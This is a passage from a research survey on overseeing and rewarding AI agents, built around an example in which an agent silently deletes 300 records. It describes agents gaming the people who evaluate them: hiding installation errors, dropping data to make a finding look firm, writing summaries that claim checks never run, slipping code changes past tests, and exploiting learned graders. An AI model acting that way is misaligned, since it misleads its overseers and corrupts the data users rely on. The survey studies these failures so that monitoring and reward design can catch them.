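A model-written summary that describes the deletion as "cleaned the data" already presents it as routine. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a method called the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, which uses an ordinary program to arrange pieces of the original record instead of having a model summarize them. The paper motivates the method with an example very close to the city's, in which dropping incomplete records can change which population an analysis represents.

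For a trajectory, the program cuts the record into pieces, such as a paragraph of the agent's reply or a command with its output. Each piece keeps its original text, an identifier and its location. The program then groups the pieces into behaviours, each linking a demand, the agent's action and the response. It sorts related behaviours by task and adds links between tasks where the record supports them. A language model, called the monitor, reads the organised record in order, with the latest task marked as current and the others as history. It lists decisions the user should check and cites the evidence by identifier. For a code repository, the program similarly links conditions, operations and results, and shows the monitor only the parts connected to the task's requirements.

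Sun and colleagues also built a benchmark for such monitors, AgentMonBench. Its three parts have 100 cases each:

- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted requirements from a task's documentation. The monitor has to find choices in the code that the documentation no longer covers.
- In SilentSwap, they changed five behaviours in each program so that it contradicted its documentation but still passed its existing tests. The monitor has to find the changes.
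- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions between people and coding agents. Each record stops just before the user objects to something, and the monitor has to identify the decision that led to the objection.

The researchers tested eight models, each with the original material and with the graph. Scores run from 0 to 1, and these are a selection:

| Task for the monitor | Model | Original | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
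| SpecGAP: identify missing requirements | Kimi K3 | 0.494 | 0.558 |
| SpecGAP: identify missing requirements | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376 | 0.372 |
| SilentSwap: locate the changed code | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.464 | 0.671 |
| SilentSwap: explain the change | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| FeedbackTrace: identify the decision | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.378 | 0.480 |
| FeedbackTrace: identify the decision | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.513 | 0.508 |

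The graph helped in most settings, but it helped models find evidence more reliably than it helped them understand it. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Sol was much better at locating the changed code but didn't explain the changes any better. GPT-5.6 Terra cited the right evidence in slightly more sessions but was slightly worse at identifying the decision. A program scored the location of changed code, and two other language models graded the rest of the measures in the table.

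These experiments test monitoring. Nobody trained an agent on the monitor's findings, so the experiments don't show whether the graph would give a better reward or how an agent would behave if its reward depended on the graph.

For the city, the graph would keep the deletion command verbatim and link it to the question about the course. The monitor might still pass over the command as routine. At most, it could flag the deletion as a decision to verify and point to step 60. Someone would then have to find out who the 300 people were.

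### What the evaluator believes about the rest

An evaluator who sees part of a trajectory has to guess at the rest. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what this does to a reward model. They assume that the evaluator forms a belief about what happened and prefers whichever trajectory has the higher expected value under that belief, with some random error. Standard reward modelling assumes that the evaluator saw everything. It therefore learns the believed value of a trajectory instead of the true value, and the two are related as follows:

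believed value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

For any one trajectory, either the overestimation or the underestimation is zero. Lang and colleagues average all these quantities over the trajectories that a policy produces, and compare the policy that training favours with the one that is truly best. They define two ways for the favoured policy to go wrong:

- Deceptive inflation means that the policy increases average overestimation and has a higher believed value than the truly best policy.
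- Overjustification means that the policy reduces average underestimation but has a lower true value than the truly best policy.

If the favoured policy isn't truly best, and training wouldn't favour the best policy, at least one of these must occur. This follows from the equation, because the favoured policy can have a higher believed value but a lower true value than the best policy only if its overestimation is higher, its underestimation is lower, or both. The result assumes unlimited comparisons, and that the same events always look the same to the evaluator. It doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive.

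Suppose the city's evaluator reads only the reports. A sound report with a firm finding is worth 10, a sound report that finds no difference is worth 8, and an unsound report is worth 0. The evaluator is 90% sure that the report with the firm finding is sound, so its believed value is 9. The evaluator fully trusts the honest report, so its believed value is 8. Training therefore favours the agent that deleted the records, although its report is worth 0. The evaluator overestimates that report by 9, which is deceptive inflation. If the evaluator's confidence in it fell below 80%, training would favour the agent that wrote the honest report.

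An evaluator's suspicion can also lead training to favour a worse report. Setting the deletion aside, suppose the evaluator gives the honest report only a 50% chance of being sound, so its believed value is 4. A second agent does the same analysis but attaches a log of every row. The log removes all doubt but wastes two points' worth of the city's time, so this report is worth 6 and the evaluator values it at 6. Training therefore favours it over the shorter report, which is actually worth 8, and this error is called overjustification.

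In the paper's examples, an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough of an empty log, the agent learns to hide error messages. In simulations, the agent switched between hiding errors and doing a normal installation exactly where the theory predicted.

A developer who knew what evaluators believed could try to correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they gave to the learning algorithm. The standard method failed in all four test settings, while the corrected one found the best policy in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the agent had used the command that hides errors. The evaluator's choices therefore contained no information about how bad it was to use that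 command, and no algorithm could have recovered it from them.

The method also needs a probability for every possible course of events, which nobody could write down for a real task. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests describing beliefs through a limited set of features instead. In one example, taken from an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared on video to be holding it, and evaluators approved. If the developer knows the evaluators believed they saw a grasp, the developer can count the approval towards grasping rather than towards holding a hand in front of a ball.

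In this model, the true value of a trajectory is the sum, over all features, of how strongly the feature is present times how much the person values it. The evaluator's feedback uses the same values, but with the strengths that the evaluator believes are present. In the city example, one feature might be "the analysis includes everyone", which the evaluator believes is present in the flawed report. A developer who knew this could attribute the approval to this feature, and then give a lower reward to the trajectory that left 300 people out.

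This approach is promising but demands a lot. Something must still detect that the 300 people are missing, or the corrected reward can't take it into account. Evaluators' beliefs must also vary. If evaluators assume that every report includes everyone, this feature is the same on both sides of every comparison, so we can't learn from their choices how much they care about it. Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained models to build a belief model flexible enough to contain the true one, without knowing the evaluator's exact features. Their paper is theoretical and leaves experiments to future work.

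### Credit for work that never happened

A shortened record can also include things that didn't happen. The oracle in NetHack is an extreme case, and Sun and colleagues describe a more ordinary one. A check of a connection to an online service passed only because the program reused a stored response instead of contacting the service. The summary "connection test passed" would accurately describe the output, but a reward based on it would be given for a test that nobody had run.

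The risk is greater if the summary draws on the agent's words. The running summary in PRInTS includes the agent's reasoning and plans as well as tool responses. In the city's analysis, an agent might write at step 61 that it will check whether the missing records affect the result. After a few rewrites of the summary, that plan could become a statement that the agent had checked. If such a statement earned a higher reward, training would make the agent more likely to write it, whether or not it had done the check.

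Developers can limit this by restricting what the summary may contain. In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use summaries to estimate coding agents' benchmark scores efficiently, not to train the agents. Their summaries have four fixed fields: the goal, the material the agent explored, the edits it made and an overview of its path. They instruct the summarising model to describe actions and edits visible in the record and not to infer whether they were correct. If the summary is used for a reward, it would also make sense to separate the agent's claims from the results that tools returned.

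### Checking a summary

Every claim in a summary should come with the number of the step that supports it. A reviewer can then check a sample of claims by reading only the cited steps. If the claim is that the agent checked the missing records, the cited step should contain the command that did so and its output. Outsiders often can't make this check. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found that only 38% of 24 automated research systems had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A developer training an agent has the full record and should make the check.

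Tracing a summary's claims back to the record catches invented claims but not omissions. The line "removed incomplete records" passes because it matches step 60, even though it leaves out how many records were removed. To find omissions, the reviewer has to start from the record and check that the summary mentions each deletion or exclusion a program has flagged there, with its numbers. An evaluator who reads "removed 300 of 2,000 records" has a reason to ask whose records they were.

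Developers can also run the same judge on the full and shortened versions of a sample of trajectories and examine the cases where its verdicts differ. They shouldn't assume that the verdict on the full record is right, since Lee and colleagues got their worst results with the full record. A person should settle each disagreement by reading the steps it depends on. For training, Lang and colleagues mention the related option of combining a few judgements of full records, which take more resources, with many judgements of partial ones.

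Agreement between the two verdicts proves less, because the judge may miss the same thing in both versions and pass the city's report each time. To test for this, a developer can take an analysis known to be sound, add a deletion like the one at step 60, rerun the later steps and check whether the deletion still appears in the summary at step 300.

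## Helping people evaluate with other models

Even if a summary mentions the deletion at step 60, the evaluator still has to realise that it matters. Another model could help, for example by looking up the deleted records and reporting that only 20% of these 300 people had found work, compared with 60% of the course-takers who stayed in the table. An evaluator who read this next to the city's report would be unlikely to approve the report.

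### Recursive reward modelling

Someone has to train the helper, and people have to be able to judge its work. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling as a way to build up this help in stages. People train the first agent, A(1), with ordinary reward modelling on a task they can judge unaided. For every later agent A(k), the procedure is as follows:

1. A(k) attempts its task.
2. A(k−1) helps the user evaluate the attempt. It might find relevant information, summarise large amounts of data, interpret A(k)'s internal workings or solve a part of the problem that the user has split off.
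3. The user gives feedback, which trains the reward model for A(k).
4. After training, A(k) helps the user evaluate A(k+1).

In the city's case, A(1) could be the model that looks up deleted records, since a person can check its answer with one query. A(2) would be the agent that analyses the course. A(3) might plan the city's whole employment budget, and the user would judge its plan with help from A(2)'s analyses.

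Leike and colleagues say that training all the agents together may work better in practice, and that the agents may even be copies of one model. The user gives feedback at every level but does a smaller share of the evaluation as k grows, leaving more of the detail to helpers. The researchers compare this to a company in which managers evaluate only the people who report to them. The comparison also suggests one way the method could fail, because bad news in a large company doesn't always reach the top.

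The procedure works only if the helper's task is simpler and narrower than the agent's. Leike and colleagues rely here on their assumption that evaluating is easier than producing. The user must also split up the evaluation without leaving anything out, because the agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. If the city has helpers for arithmetic, charts and prose but none that checks who is in the data, the agent can drop records without losing any reward. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to split the evaluation and another could look for omissions. The second agent would have to notice on its own that no helper checks for missing records.

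### An analogy from logic

Leike and colleagues support their proposal with an analogy that Irving and colleagues introduced in 2018. In ordinary reward modelling, the agent proposes a behaviour x and the user checks it. If the user's verdict is yes or no, this resembles the logical statement

∃x. φ(x)

which means "there is an x for which φ is true", where φ stands for the user's approval. With a helper, the statement becomes

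∃x ∀y. φ(x, y)

or "there is an x such that φ is true for every y". Agent A(2) proposes x, A(1) responds with y, and the user judges them together. For the city, x could be a report, y an objection to it, and φ(x, y) the claim that the report survives the objection. A sound report survives every objection. Nobody could go through them all, but the evaluator only needs to hear the strongest one.

Each further level of recursion adds a quantifier, and the quantifiers alternate between "there is" and "for every". Leike and colleagues point out that basically every formal statement mathematicians care about needs only a finite number of alternations. They take this to suggest that recursive reward modelling could cover a very broad range of tasks.

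The analogy explains how someone could reach a verdict they couldn't reach alone, but it doesn't show that training will produce the helper they need. The symbol ∀ covers every possible objection, but a trained helper produces only those it has learned to produce. If A(1)'s output leaves out the 300 people, the user tests the report against weaker objections and approves it. The analogy also assumes that the user judges correctly after seeing the right objection, which only experiments with people can establish.

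Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether errors accumulate from one level to the next. If A(1) misses deletions, A(2) can learn that it isn't penalized for deleting awkward records, and A(3)'s budget will then depend on flawed analyses. Leike and colleagues suggest that training could reduce such errors, for example by using several helpers or by training agents to look for mistakes. If each helper misses a problem 30% of the time, two helpers with independent errors would both miss it only 9% of the time, but two copies of the same model could both miss it almost 30% of the time.

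### Summarising whole books

The largest test of these ideas, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), trained models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family to summarise whole novels. A program cuts each book into passages of about 600 tokens (words or parts of words), which gives about 200 passages for an average book. The model summarises each passage. The program then joins 10 to 13 of these summaries into a new text, which the same model summarises. This continues, usually for three rounds, until one summary covers the whole book. Each summary is meant to be 5 to 10 times shorter than its input. The model also sees earlier summaries from the same round, so that it has some idea of the story so far.

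People supplied the feedback but never judged a whole book during training. A labeller worked on a single node of the tree, made up of an input text and its summary, and either wrote a summary or chose the better of two. Above the lowest level, the input was a set of model-written summaries, and the labeller judged the new summary against those instead of the book. The researchers trained a reward model on the comparisons and then used reinforcement learning. They treated each node as a separate task and passed no reward between nodes, so the reward for summarising a passage did not depend on how that summary affected the summary of the book.

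Labellers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarise it. Together, this took over 50 times as long as one task in the tree. In the time they needed to label 100,000 of these smaller tasks, they could have read and summarised at most 2,000 books.

For the final test, the researchers used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, which the models had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5. Human summaries sometimes received these ratings too. On average, however, the model's summaries were clearly worse than the human ones, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned his presidency.

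Wu and colleagues first trained models only on the first subtree, meaning the opening 10 to 13 passages of a book and the one summary that combines them. These models summarised whole books about as well as models trained on the full tree. The skill carried over to the rest of the book, which is encouraging, but the experiment provides no evidence that feedback at higher levels of the tree adds anything, and recursive reward modelling depends on that feedback. The last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers could not explain why and did not rule out a bug. One possible cause is that labellers agreed less often when their input summaries were incoherent, which would make labels less reliable higher up.

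Summaries of whole books received lower ratings than summaries at any single level, because mistakes from every level accumulated in the final text. Extra training on the lowest level generally led to better ratings one level up, although the researchers did not measure this systematically.

The other failure came from splitting up the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given little text beyond the passage and wrote that it was a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues expect similar trouble with mystery novels, where the importance of a detail may become clear only much later.

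In the city's analysis, as in a mystery novel, an early detail can matter much later. If a program cut the trajectory into pieces of 10 steps, one labeller could correctly approve the summary "removed incomplete records" for steps 51 to 60, and a second could correctly approve a higher-level summary that repeats it, without either having to ask how the removal affects the percentage at step 300.

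Letting labellers consult the original text would reduce this problem, but Wu and colleagues decided against it, partly because their models could process only short texts.

### Critiques

A model can point to possible flaws in the work instead of replacing the record with a summary. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to imitate human critiques of short summaries. They then asked people to find as many flaws as they could in new summaries, and showed some of the people eight critiques written by the model.

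People with this help found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. When the summary came from a model, they found at least one flaw in 78% of cases, against 54% without help. But a person who sees eight complaints may simply accept bad ones. To test for this, the researchers had some people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, and later asked these writers to check the critiques that others had made:

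| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Found the deliberate flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The share of critiques that were valid hardly changed. But people made more critiques, so these figures imply that the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Even with help, people missed the deliberate flaw more than half the time.

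Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models recognised flawed answers with how well they explained the flaws. They found no clear sign that the gap between these two abilities closes as models get larger. A model may therefore correctly classify the city's report as flawed without telling the evaluator about the 300 people.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used reward modelling to train CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. People who can't find a bug also can't tell whether a critic has missed it, so the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The researchers asked for bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors, who knew which bugs they had inserted, then rated several critiques of the altered code. The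 researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings and used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to score well on that reward model.

On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also caught many more deliberately inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent a median of 50 minutes on each example. However, its critiques contained more non-existent bugs and a larger number of trivial complaints than human critiques. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's critiques were more thorough than reviewers working alone, and they reported fewer non-existent problems than CriticGPT.

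Longer critiques catch more real bugs but also contain more false claims. McAleese and colleagues controlled this by generating 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length modifier × number of passages criticised

A larger length modifier favours longer critiques. The researchers don't know which setting gives the best training labels, because testing each one would require a separate, expensive training run. In the city's case, a critic set to catch everything might list the problem along with forty complaints about rounding and chart colours, and the evaluator might never reach the deletion.

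In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one person had already rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the answer had a problem that substantially lowered its rating. Second reviewers who worked without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably overstates how much the critiques helped, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged.

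McAleese and colleagues describe their critic as only the first step of recursive reward modelling. It mostly reviewed short pieces of code, without multiple files or a repository. They did not study bugs spread over many lines, and they did not train a model on labels from reviewers who used the critic. They assume that catching more bugs leads to better training, but warn that critics may introduce consistent biases.

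### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is too hard to judge, another critique might help. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on multiple-choice exam questions. At the first level, a person saw two answers with their reasoning, wrote a critique and chose an answer. At the second level, someone else also saw two such critiques. The third level added two critiques of those critiques. In some experiments people had written all the earlier material, and in others a smaller or larger version of the language model Qwen2.5 had. The table gives the percentage of questions that people answered correctly.

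| Exam and source of earlier material | No earlier material | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, people | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| English, people | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| Harder maths, smaller model | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Harder maths, larger model | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| Harder English, smaller model | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |

When people wrote everything, accuracy rose at every level. Extra effort alone doesn't explain the rise, because a third-level critique takes about as much work as seven answers, and a majority vote over seven answers reached only 85.9% in maths and 57.0% in English.

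When a model had written the earlier material, accuracy rose for two levels and then fell by 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points. The falls are small and may be partly due to chance, but they don't support adding a third level. Wen and colleagues also found that current models are notably limited in writing higher-level critiques themselves.

Exam questions suit this method well, because the evaluator can see where two answers differ and has everything needed to choose between them in the question itself. But if two agents analysing a dataset had both dropped the incomplete records, they would agree, and the evaluator would have no disagreement to investigate. Their reports could also go through any number of rounds of critique without anyone looking at the raw data.

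### When evaluators trust the helper too much

A helper model that is usually right can still make evaluation worse if people follow it when it is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied this in people checking facts, using cases where a model had low confidence in its own verdict, and varied how much of the model's work people saw. Showing people only the evidence the model had found, along with search results, was the only form of help that raised accuracy when the model was right without lowering it when the model was wrong. It raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, a difference too small to count as an effect. The forms of help that raised accuracy most when the model was right also lowered it most when the model was wrong, so they brought no overall gain.

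*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were shown a model's two most likely answers. The analysis covered 122 items on which the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 items the model had got right, and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on the 76 it had got wrong. The paper interprets this difference as overreliance. However, even careful evaluators would show some difference, because the two answers always include the correct one when the model's first choice is right, but not always when it is wrong.

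In another version of the experiment, people gave the model parts of the problem to solve and never saw its answer to the whole. This did not produce the same difference, but it didn't help much either. On the items the model had got right, these people scored 25.1 points below those who saw two answers, which put them about 8 points below people who had no help. Splitting up the task protected people from the model's wrong answers, but it also withheld correct answers that would have helped them.

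These results suggest that a helper would be more useful to the city if it reported whose records disappeared at step 60 than if it only said whether the report is sound. An evaluator can check the missing records with a query but would have to take the verdict on trust.

### People checking agents' work

Agent trajectories are harder to check than single facts. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. With the existing display, which listed the agent's steps with summaries in between, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then tried three other designs. Focusing on the steps gave people useful context but could lead them to trust the agent too much.

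Finally, they built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy was not meaningfully better. In the city's case, such an interface might list the assumption that incomplete records can be left out. The evaluator would then see the problem but could still consider it harmless. Faster checking is useful if accuracy stays the same, because people can label more in an hour. The extra confidence would do harm if a developer gave more weight to labels from confident evaluators.

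One precaution is to have people judge the trajectory before they see the model's assessment. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers looked for unsupported claims in the work of industrial agents. They made their own assessment before comparing it with a model's, and the whole review took 8 to 12 minutes per trajectory. The model tended to be better at finding unsupported claims in later steps, probably because it had more context by then. A model with the same tendency would be less reliable on early steps, when agents often make decisions that the rest of the work depends on.

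*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) used the opposite order. Models first proposed the critical step, meaning the error that decided the outcome, and three people then labelled each trajectory. On 24 of 110 software-engineering trajectories, no two people chose the same step, and the researchers left these out of their benchmark. They also compared the models' proposals with the final human labels and concluded that no single model consistently determined the labels. This doesn't rule out undue influence, since people could have followed different models on different trajectories.

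Thorough checking takes much longer than 12 minutes. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two professional annotators checked 20 trajectories from research agents, each with about 155 actions and 286 claims. At 10 to 20 seconds per item, one pass took between 75 minutes and two and a half hours per trajectory, or 25 to 50 hours in total. The annotators settled their disagreements by discussion, and the researchers used the results to improve the instructions for an evaluator model. This saves far more human time than it takes if the model then checks thousands of trajectories, but the instructions won't cover any kind of error that both annotators missed.

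Developers could also train critics specifically for agents. In *Counsel* (2026), a model critiques individual steps of a trajectory and then judges whether each one contains an error, and people annotate the results. Developers could use such annotations to train agent critics, just as human ratings were used to train CriticGPT.

All these studies of agents use a single level of help. No published experiment seems to have run several levels of recursive reward modelling on agents, with each trained agent helping people to train a more capable one, so we don't know whether errors would accumulate or fade from level to level. The closest evidence comes from the work on books and exam questions, and in both cases the benefit of higher levels was doubtful once models were producing the intermediate material.

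### When experts can judge but have little time

Some tasks have no objective check. An expert can judge the results, but training requires far more judgements than the expert has time to make. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested ways to get more training value from a small number of expert reviews. They trained one small model to write short stories and another to plan experiments in AI alignment research.

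In each case, a copy of the small model served as the grader during training. At intervals, an expert reviewed new samples of the work in writing and gave scores, and the researchers used these reviews to improve the grader. No human expert took part. A stronger model played that role, which allowed the researchers to measure how good the results would have been if the expert had scored everything. They report the share of the possible improvement that each method achieved:

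share recovered = (expert's score after training − score before training) / (best achievable score − score before training)

The scores are averages over many test tasks. A score of 100% is the result of training on the expert's scores for every sample, which is taken as the best achievable.

| Grader | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Small model without expert reviews | 8% | 39% |
| Small model with a rubric based on expert reviews | up to 35% | about 35% |
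| Small model trained on fewer expert reviews | about 80% | 100% |
| Small model trained on more expert reviews | 100% | 100% |

A rubric (a written list of criteria) helped with the stories but not the research plans. Training the grader on the expert's reviews worked much better. It recovered all of the improvement in research plans with a tenth of the reviews, and about 80% of the improvement in stories with as little as a twentieth.

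When Ye and Benton trained a grader for stories on scores alone, the story-writing model learned to exploit it within 200 training steps of every update. The model took much longer to exploit graders trained on written reviews. Given the same amount of data, a grader trained on the reviewers' comments without their scores did as well as one trained on both. This makes sense if the grader can learn from a comment why a story is weak, which it can't learn from a score.

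The experiments covered two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and a model's preferences are simpler than those of real experts. The stories and plans were only about 1,000 words long, so the expert could read each one in full. Even the smallest training budget started with about 3,000 expert reviews, which would take 30,000 hours if the expert had to spend ten hours reading a 300-step trajectory for each one. For work like the city's analysis, the expert would therefore also need a helper that finds the few steps worth reading, and the developer would have to test whether it finds step 60.

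## Writing down what counts as success

An expert who has no time to review thousands of attempts can write a rubric that lists what to look for and have a model do the checking. The model checks each criterion separately, and a formula combines the verdicts into one reward. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) say that an effective rubric has criteria that are explicit, organised, independent of one another, and specific enough for a second evaluator to reach the same verdict.

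### A rubric for the city's report

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combine yes-or-no verdicts as a weighted average:

reward = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of weights

The verdict is 1 if the work meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A fourth kind, pitfalls, covers mistakes to avoid and has a weight of 0.9. With the first three weights, a rubric for the city's question might look like this:

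| Item | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The analysis covers everyone in the data, or the report says who is missing | 1.0 |
| 2 | The report compares people who took the course with people who didn't | 1.0 |
| 3 | Every percentage in the report matches the agent's final table | 0.7 |
| 4 | The headline quotes the final table correctly | 0.7 |
| 5 | The report includes a chart | 0.3 |

Suppose the agent makes three attempts. Attempt A deletes the 300 records and writes a polished report, so it fails only item 1. Attempt B keeps all the records and correctly finds no visible benefit, but has no chart. Attempt C also keeps all the records and has a chart, but its headline misprints 48% as 46%, so it fails items 3 and 4. The weights add up to 3.7, so A's reward is 2.7/3.7, or 0.73. The table also shows what happens if the developer removes an item.

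| Attempt | All five items | Without item 4 | Without item 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: records deleted | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| B: sound, no chart | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| C: sound, one misprint | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

Items 3 and 4 overlap, so C loses 1.4 points of weight for one misprint, more than A loses for leaving out 300 people. Removing item 4 puts C ahead of A. It would be much worse to remove item 1, because A would then get full marks and its chart would put it ahead of B. Training would favour A, which deleted the records, even if the judge checked every remaining item correctly.

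Scoring item 1 also depends on what the judge can see. In the experiments below, judges mostly read only the final answer, and A's report never mentions the deletion. Catching it would require giving the judge the row counts from the trajectory or having a program compare them.

Even with item 1, A keeps 73% of the reward. A developer could avoid this by capping the reward at a low value unless the work meets certain requirements. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this for web applications in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*. An application with invalid code gets 0, and one that fails to run gets 0.1. The rubric, which people developed with a model's help, applies only to working applications and gives them more than 0.2 and up to 1.0. The city could similarly cap the reward at 0.1 for any analysis that doesn't account for all 2,000 people.

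### Rubrics for single answers

Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics on medical and scientific questions, with about 20,000 prompts in each field. Larger language models wrote the rubrics, usually from a reference answer. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per question. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the main baseline, the same judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

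The best rubric method, in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, beat this baseline by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was 7%. The single rating worked better than the weighted average, but it makes a low reward harder to trace to a particular criterion. A generic list of criteria used for all questions did worse than rubrics written for each question.

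A smaller experiment on HealthBench compared sources of criteria:

| Basis of the training reward | Test score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Using either a reference answer or a model-written rubric alone added about 8 points, and using both added 12. Models given a reference answer wrote criteria that worked about as well as human-written ones. However, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so part of the gain may reflect its biases.

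In another test, removing the pitfalls from model-written rubrics left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty predicting which mistakes will matter. Item 1 in the city's rubric requires this kind of prediction.

### Rubrics for research plans

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans, a task whose real outcome is slow and expensive to observe. They took the criteria for judging plans from published papers. One language model read each paper and extracted a research goal, a reference solution and a list of criteria that a good plan must meet. A second model selected the best examples and kept ten criteria for each.

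A frozen copy of the original Qwen3-30B graded the plans. Grading was easier than planning because the grader had the criteria and the reference solution, which the model writing the plans did not. For each criterion, the grader checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding unnecessary cost, and listed any it violated. A criterion counted as met only if the grader listed no violations. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words.

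The researchers then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from the trained and original models for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons and gave it an average of 7.89 out of 10, against 7.31 for the original's. The advantage was uneven:

| Criterion | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
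| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

This is better evidence than a score from another model, though nobody carried out the plans. It also shows that the reward didn't reliably discourage unnecessary cost. Avoiding such cost was one of the guidelines, but the grader was poor at judging it, and the trained model's plans became more complicated.

### Researching the topic first

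A model that writes criteria from memory can only include what it already knows. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested whether searching first helps in *DR Tulu*, which describes an agent that searches the web and scientific papers and then writes a long report with citations. They trained an early version of the agent for 500 steps with each type of fixed rubric and averaged its scores on four benchmarks. The average rose from 54.7 before this training to 54.8 with general criteria for all questions, 55.6 with criteria written from memory, and 56.7 with criteria written after a search.

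*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) took this further with DR-Rubric. A model first researches each question over several rounds of searching, with later searches building on earlier findings. It looks for facts, requirements and common mistakes, and turns them into yes-or-no criteria. The reward is the unweighted average of the results. For the city, the model might find that people who drop out of training programmes often differ from those who finish, which would lead to a criterion like item 1.

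The researchers compared rubric sources by training the same 8-billion-parameter agent on about 1,000 tasks per round. ResearchQA and DeepResearchBench test research reports, and GPQA and MMLU-Pro are exams.

| Source of the rubrics | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting agent) | 69.9 | 39.4 | 50.8 | 73.8 |
| The benchmarks' own criteria | 73.2 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 71.5 |
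| GPT-5 | 73.7 | 43.0 | 54.0 | 74.8 |
| Gemini | 71.7 | 41.5 | 57.3 | 75.0 |
| The agent itself, third round | 72.4 | 39.5 | 55.8 | 78.0 |

Rubrics from GPT-5 did slightly better on research reports than the benchmarks' own criteria, by half a point or less, even though the benchmarks' criteria resemble those used in the test. This comparison varies who wrote the rubric, not whether the writer did research first, so the experiment with DR Tulu is more direct evidence that searching helps.

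Scores from different papers are not comparable here. Mei and colleagues used DR Tulu as a baseline and measured its ResearchQA score at 67.1, whereas Shao and colleagues reported 75.7 for it. Mei and colleagues replaced live search with a simulated search system, which may explain part of the gap.

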